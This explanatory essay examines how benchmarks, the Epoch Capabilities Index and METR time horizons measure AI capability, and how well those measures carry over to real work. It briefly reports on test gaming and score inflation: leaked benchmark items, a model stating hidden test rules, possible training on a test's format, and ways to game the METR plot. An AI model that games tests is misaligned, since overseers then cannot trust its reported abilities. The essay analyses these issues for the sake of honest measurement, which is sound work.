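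The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But it will also have missed some leaks, because an item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer.

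A controlled experiment gives a cleaner estimate of how much leaked test items raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers gave the same small model further training on different sets of examples. With 15,000 clean examples, it averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. With a slightly smaller set that included every item from those benchmarks three times, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%. The leaked items therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

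Developers often respond to leakage by moving to a newer test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, where Jain later found the looked-up fixes. A newer test may also be harder, so a lower score is hard to interpret. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, a newly written set of coding tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, which shows that many of the tasks can be solved, but Haiku's lower score could still reflect leakage in the old test, the difficulty of the new one, or both.

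A parallel version of the same test is more informative, and it can also detect overfitting, where a developer trains a model on so many tasks of one kind that it does well on them without improving as much on other kinds. Lo and Lo made MaxxBench by changing either the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updating the automatic checks to match. A change can be as small as requiring file names in lower case. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

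Both models kept more than 80% of their original score, so most of the ability carried over. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. The changes may have made some tasks harder for any programmer, and comparing two models cannot separate that effect from overfitting.

Overstated scores do more harm to a forecast if they overstate newer models' ability more than older models', because scores then rise faster than ability. If the overstatement were constant, it would do little harm, because the forecaster could raise the required score to allow for it. The same study provides some sign that the overstatement is growing. On nine of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden checks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. For a task about harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the checks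 required, though its instructions gave none. A model might guess such ranges from general knowledge of choral music, so the difference between the two versions is better evidence than any single case.

An accurate score can still overstate general ability because of what the benchmark leaves out. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check. In a workplace, tasks depend on other people's tasks, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

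For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with AI agents, and studied the third that had at least three user messages. Users in those sessions switched between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and running programs, whereas a typical benchmark task is to fix a single reported problem. It is unclear whether this difference affects success. When the researchers split 700 benchmark tasks into several steps, the cost roughly doubled, but the success rate did not change consistently. Automatic scoring may be a larger problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software maintainers would not have accepted many of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

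### Scores that understate ability

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, controls what the model can see and remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, on which GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game again and again. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

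A harness can also supply ability that the model lacks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-built harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, objects to harnesses that rely on knowledge of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as the developer reports them and their cost.

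Faulty test questions also hold scores down. Suppose models get no credit for the 6.5% of MMLU questions that contain errors. A model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly then scores 88.8%, and one that answers 99% of them correctly scores 92.6%. The second model makes a fifth as many mistakes on the sound questions but scores less than 4 points higher. No model could score above 93.5%, so a forecaster waiting for a score of 95% would never see it.

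Some tests are hard because their creators filtered them, keeping only the questions an existing model got wrong. If that model had answered 80% of the original pool correctly, it scores zero on the filtered test. A successor that still gets those questions right and also solves half of the rest scores 50% on the filtered test and 90% on the pool. ANLI, a test of whether a statement is consistent with a description, took filtering unusually far. Its creators built it in three rounds, each time training a model on the earlier questions and asking workers to write new ones that would fool it. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* notes that GPT-3 had only just begun to improve on ANLI when it was already improving steadily on most other tests.

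Finnveden argued that there is no good reason to expect AI to reach human level at every task at once, so it will probably remain below human level at some tasks long after it has become transformative. Repeated filtering tends to select those tasks, even if they rarely come up in real work.

In 2020 he did not think filtering had gone that far. He guessed instead that a language model that beat all the tests of that time would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks, because the tests gave little direct evidence about long-term planning or new scientific ideas. He did expect that such a model could be adapted to customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance.

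### Chollet's argument and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's more general objection to benchmark scores is that skill at known tasks is different from intelligence. A developer can give a system almost any particular skill by providing enough training examples or by programming in the solution. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player but can do nothing else. Chollet views intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. If he is right, scores on familiar tasks could rise to 100% without AI coming close to AGI.

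The argument weakens forecasts of advanced AI less than forecasts of AGI in his sense. A system that learned slowly could still do a lot of skilled work if its developers had trained it on enough of that work. But advanced AI also has to do AI research, where new problems come up all the time and a slow learner would be at a disadvantage.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning efficiency. In the first two versions, the system sees a few examples of a visual puzzle, infers the rule and applies it to a new case. Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still considered it a surprising advance in adapting to new tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024). *ARC Prize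 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. Its games have no stated rules or goals, so the system has to discover the goal by playing. The table shows some leading models' scores under ARC Prize's standard harness and, where available, under a harness that is adapted to the provider's settings and preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

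| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | – |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. By the measure that Chollet's foundation chose, AI went from a score of almost nothing to human level in about six months. That makes it hard to maintain that current models are good only at tasks they already know. Outside the benchmark, ARC Prize's organisers see similar abilities in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, a proof no model could have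 recalled because it did not yet exist.

However, the efficiency measure counts only the moves a system makes in a game, not its computation between moves or its training beforehand. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. A person who has played a few dozen video games has had far less practice than a model could have had in training, so the human might be more efficient if all prior experience were counted.

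Developers can also train for this kind of game, now that the format is public. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 was available. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it was level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common game mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain to better reasoning, and the two explanations could both be right.

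Small specialised systems also get respectable scores. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, that reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard without first being trained on other data. So a middling score on that test does not require general ability, though a very high one might.

ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize does not regard a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the test covers only a limited set of closed environments. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The series has always aimed at whatever gap remains between AI and people, though critics could call this moving the goalposts. That aim affects how forecasters should read the scores, because a test built around the remaining gap will start with low scores even if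 the gap is small. ARC-AGI-3's first results were all below 1%, and they were a very poor guide to how long the test would last.

### Why equal gains in score can be unequal gains in ability

Part of the steepness of those results comes from the scoring rule. For each level of a game,

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 100%. The human figure is that of the second-best of ten first-time players. Suppose that player needed 10 actions. A system that needs 100 scores 1%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. One that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 10 scores 100%. Halving the number of actions adds 3 points at the bottom of this scale and 75 at the top. The reference player also makes the scale easy to misread. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a model that seems to be only halfway to human performance is already about average.

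Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, but equal gains in that percentage do not represent equal gains in ability. A rise from 50% to 60% removes one error in five, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes ten in eleven. The value of each gain depends on the use. Someone who checks every answer may find a model with 60% accuracy helpful. But in a job with 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 89% of the time finishes about 10% of jobs, while one at 99% finishes 82%. A model at 50% or 60% would almost never finish.

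A score ranks models on a test more reliably than it measures how far apart they are. Rescaling scores to run from chance to the maximum, as Finnveden did, sets the two ends of the scale but not the spacing between them.

The choice of measure matters when a forecaster extends a trend in scores. Suppose that the best score in four successive years is 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. Progress is slowing if it is measured in points, since each gain is half the previous one, but steady if it is measured by the error rate, which halves every year. The scores alone cannot show which description is closer to the growth of the underlying ability. They also don't show that a model has become twice as capable, or that AI is halfway to matching skilled people. Combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and time horizons based on how long tasks take people, use different units, but the spacing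 of those units also depends on assumptions.

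## Combining many tests into one measure of capability

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. They also can't distinguish between very weak models because, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out, a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR instead converts a model's success rate on a set of tasks into the time people need for those tasks.

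### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They give each model *m* a capability C_m, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. They then assume that

score(m, b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α_b, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability, and α_b is large. Examiners use similar statistical models, known as item response theory, to compare pupils who took different exams.

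Overlapping results can link an easy test to a hard one. Suppose there are three tests, each with a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. An older model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the medium one. By the formula, a score of 73% means the model's capability is one unit above the test's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below. The older model's capability is therefore 1, and the medium test's difficulty is 2. A newer model scores 88% on the medium test, which puts its capability two units above that test's difficulty, at 4. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 4. The formula then predicts that the newer model would score 98% on the easy test and the older model 5% on the hard test, although the newer model hasn't taken the easy test and the older model hasn't taken the hard one.

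Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared prediction errors. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because these models add little overlap. The scale is least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

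The units are arbitrary, because the predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty doubled and every slope halved, or if every capability and difficulty rose by 10. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving an old common-sense test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ratio between two scores depends on where the zero is, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4. The relative sizes of gaps don't depend on the units, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, would be about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on any such scale. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method with larger numbers, and recent models score above 100 on it.

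The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This trend is linear, which the method did not guarantee, since the formula doesn't include dates or compute. But the linearity depends on the spacing of the scale, which comes from the assumed sigmoid. If benchmark data can only rank models, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests, the ECI cannot show whether AI progress is accelerating. Forecasters can use the index to follow a trend after any one benchmark saturates, but it does not indicate what score would amount to advanced AI.

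### How much one number explains

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. They checked how well this assumption works by comparing predicted benchmark scores with actual ones. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

They also used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which are not part of it. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. Together with the observational scaling laws, in which a few underlying numbers accounted for most differences between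 models, this is good evidence that a model's results in some subjects predict its results in others.

The correlation between test scores is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, newer AI models have usually had more compute, more data and better training than older ones, so their scores rise together even on skills that have little in common. The common factor could therefore mostly measure how recent and expensive a model is.

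The single number leaves out some differences between companies' models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

The common factor could also weaken over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a program can check the answers. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If training improves some skills much faster than others, the growth of a combined score depends heavily on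 which benchmarks it includes.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon measures capability in a unit people already understand, human working time. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.
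2. A model attempts each task several times with suitable tools, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task length.
4. The points where the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve, which can be written as

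p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for *t* gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The table applies these formulas to two invented models that do equally well on two-hour tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 80% | 67% |
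| Success on 2-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 20% | 33% |
| Slope β | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% time horizon | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

The two models have the same 50% time horizon, but B is less reliable on short tasks, so its 80% time horizon is a quarter as long. Real models can have gaps like this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

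A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

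### The estimates since 2025

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The leading models' 50% time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how this changed the estimates for some models, with 95% intervals in brackets. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%, so the later rows are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

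| Model | Added or released | 50% time horizon, 170 tasks | 50% time horizon, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12.0 h (5.3–66) |
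| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | about 16 h |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. For all models since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The models had not changed, so these drops in the doubling time came mainly from the choice of tasks.

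Even the larger suite could not measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that the model fails to 
set an upper limit, and the suite had few of these. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval was more than twice as long as any task the model had attempted.

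In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which reached roughly 16 hours (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*), and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, growth is about ten times a year, compared with a little over three times a year at the original rate. The new doubling time is shorter than the January estimate for models since 2023 (4.3 months) but longer than the one for models since 2024 (2.9 months). The update also added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models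 did worse on those that call for judgement.

Time horizons at 80% are much lower and less certain. METR's curve gave a little over an hour for Opus 4.6. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That figure comes from converting ECI scores into time horizons, as Ho and colleagues had done on a smaller range, rather than from direct measurement. To rise from about one hour in February to 26.7 hours in September, the 80% time horizon would have to double roughly every six weeks, more than twice as fast as METR's trend. The conversion probably accounts for some of that increase. Naam cites the figure to criticise it, because it is far above what OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

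For a forecast, the doubling time matters more than any model's exact time horizon. Going from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes 3.4 doublings. That is about one year if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about two years if each takes seven. If Mythos Preview's true time horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling time later.

### Objections to the time horizon

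The chart looks more precise than its human times justify. METR typically collected about four attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite. METR's testers averaged about five years of relevant experience, but they started each task without background knowledge of the project, as a new contractor would, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

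The testers may also have lacked a strong reason to hurry. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a variant of the time-horizon measure that compares the model's success rates with the testers' own. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost caught up with the testers, which produced the absurd figure in the title. If well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation would give 35.9 minutes. The predicted date of human-level performance moved much less, from early to late 2026.

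METR's reply in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) is similar. Other reasonable conventions for timing people could change the time horizons by more than 25%, but the important thing is to apply one convention consistently. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even fairly large errors in their lengths hardly change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler's independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by that factor in just over four months.

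The reply is less convincing for the recent acceleration. METR concedes that most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the trend in the years when models reached those tasks. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and that this can't be tested with METR's public data.

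The tasks also cover only a small part of intellectual work. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 16-hour result for software is no evidence that a model can do most of what people do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR agrees, having found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels. Time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In some fields the method does not work. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and METR's author says he still does not know why.

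Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, as benchmark tasks usually are. METR rated its tasks for messiness in its 2025 paper, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the paper's main result should have been the chart for the messiest half, where no model's success rate exceeded 30%. METR does not dispute that agents do worse on messier tasks. It says it made the tasks self-contained and well specified to be fair to both people and models, and warns that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work.

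Marcus also objects that 50% is a low bar, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. METR accepts that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. But to measure a 99% time horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. That is a reasonable guess about the growth rate, but the current 99% time horizon is still unknown.

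The 80% figure has its own problem, because one curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had failed a few. Its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply for longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

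A few tasks can have a large effect on the result. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR answers that errors tend to affect all models in the same direction, so comparisons are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. It still advises against drawing conclusions from a lead of 10% or 20%.

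Developers can also train for the test. Public descriptions show that many of the tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours concern cybersecurity or machine learning, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could easily produce more training material on those subjects. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private. When it removed the public ones, most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from its high scores on a handful of machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of optimisation problem. Adding longer tasks, as METR did in January and November, reduces the influence of any single task, but it is slow and expensive, and models have so far caught up quickly with each enlargement.

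### Whether an hour is always the same step

The time-horizon chart is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 models' results on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and used the same data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard curve did, especially for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

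They then plotted each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled the axis, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart may be a sound measure of ability in software tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. The chart is also more like the ECI than it appears, since both place models and tasks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. This similarity may help explain why the two agree so well.

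The labels matter more for forecasts, which extend the chart to tasks lasting months or years. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly steady relationship will continue beyond the 30-hour tasks in their data. Difficulty might rise steeply, or it might level off again, in which case time horizons would shoot up without much improvement in the models. METR is also wary of such long time horizons. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, but none of the tasks METR describes involve working with a person over several exchanges. So it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's regular feedback.

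An AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on the length of tasks it could complete, so METR finds it plausible that this length will eventually grow faster than exponentially. There is little data on when that might happen, and in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the parameter that controls it can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

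### What drives the trend

Both charts plot capability against release date, so they mix compute growth with algorithmic progress, as other forecasts based on release dates do. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent rate of about ten times a year to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer expand so quickly. METR's investigation at Anthropic found a different cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, even though growth in training compute has not sped up.

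The trend in time horizons can't by itself show how much of the growth comes from training compute and how much from algorithmic progress. Suppose that time horizons grow 10× a year, that they depend on effective compute through a power law, and that training compute grows 5× a year. If algorithmic progress contributes another factor of 2 a year, effective compute grows 10× a year, the same rate as the time horizon. If it contributes a factor of 6 instead, effective compute grows 30× a year. Both cases produce the same trend until growth in training compute slows. If developers stopped increasing training compute, the time horizon would double every 12 months in the first case and about every 7 months in the second.

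## How test results compare with real work

Time horizons and combined indexes are both based mostly on tasks that a program can score. Forecasters who use them to predict when advanced AI will arrive need to know how well success on these tasks carries over to paid work. METR and OpenAI have both measured this, mainly in software and AI research.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the change and decide whether to accept it.

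For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

Such decisions are partly subjective, so METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34% therefore becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

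Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some rejected changes were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. The benchmark shows a large improvement between the two because, on many problems where the older model's changes had failed the tests, the newer model's changes passed them and were rejected only for code quality.

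The models had one attempt, while a human developer gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. METR also expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. For these reasons, it does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code.

It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

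Faulty tests can also make scores too low. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an OpenAI audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. There was only one problem out of 27 on which METR's maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests, but they were applying a stricter standard than whether the code works. A model's score could therefore understate how often it writes working code and overstate how often it writes code that a project would accept.

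### Developers working with and without AI

Reviewing finished code leaves out the time people spend directing a model and correcting its work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure AI's effect on total working time. The trial included 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI. At that time, the leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help.

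A larger trial followed, with about 40 developers. In its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, METR concluded that newer models were speeding developers up, but that the trial's design no longer worked. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to save them a lot of time and did not want to risk having to work without it. This removed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer showed how much work they had put into it.

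METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*, 2026). The direction is fairly clear, though. In about a year, AI tools went from slowing down experienced developers to probably helping them, while METR's time horizon for the best models rose from under two hours to about 12 hours.

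### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives success rates for tasks that the company's researchers assigned to coding agents in the course of their work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

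The rates differ widely by type of task. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from its report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories and may include some of the narrower ones.

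| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

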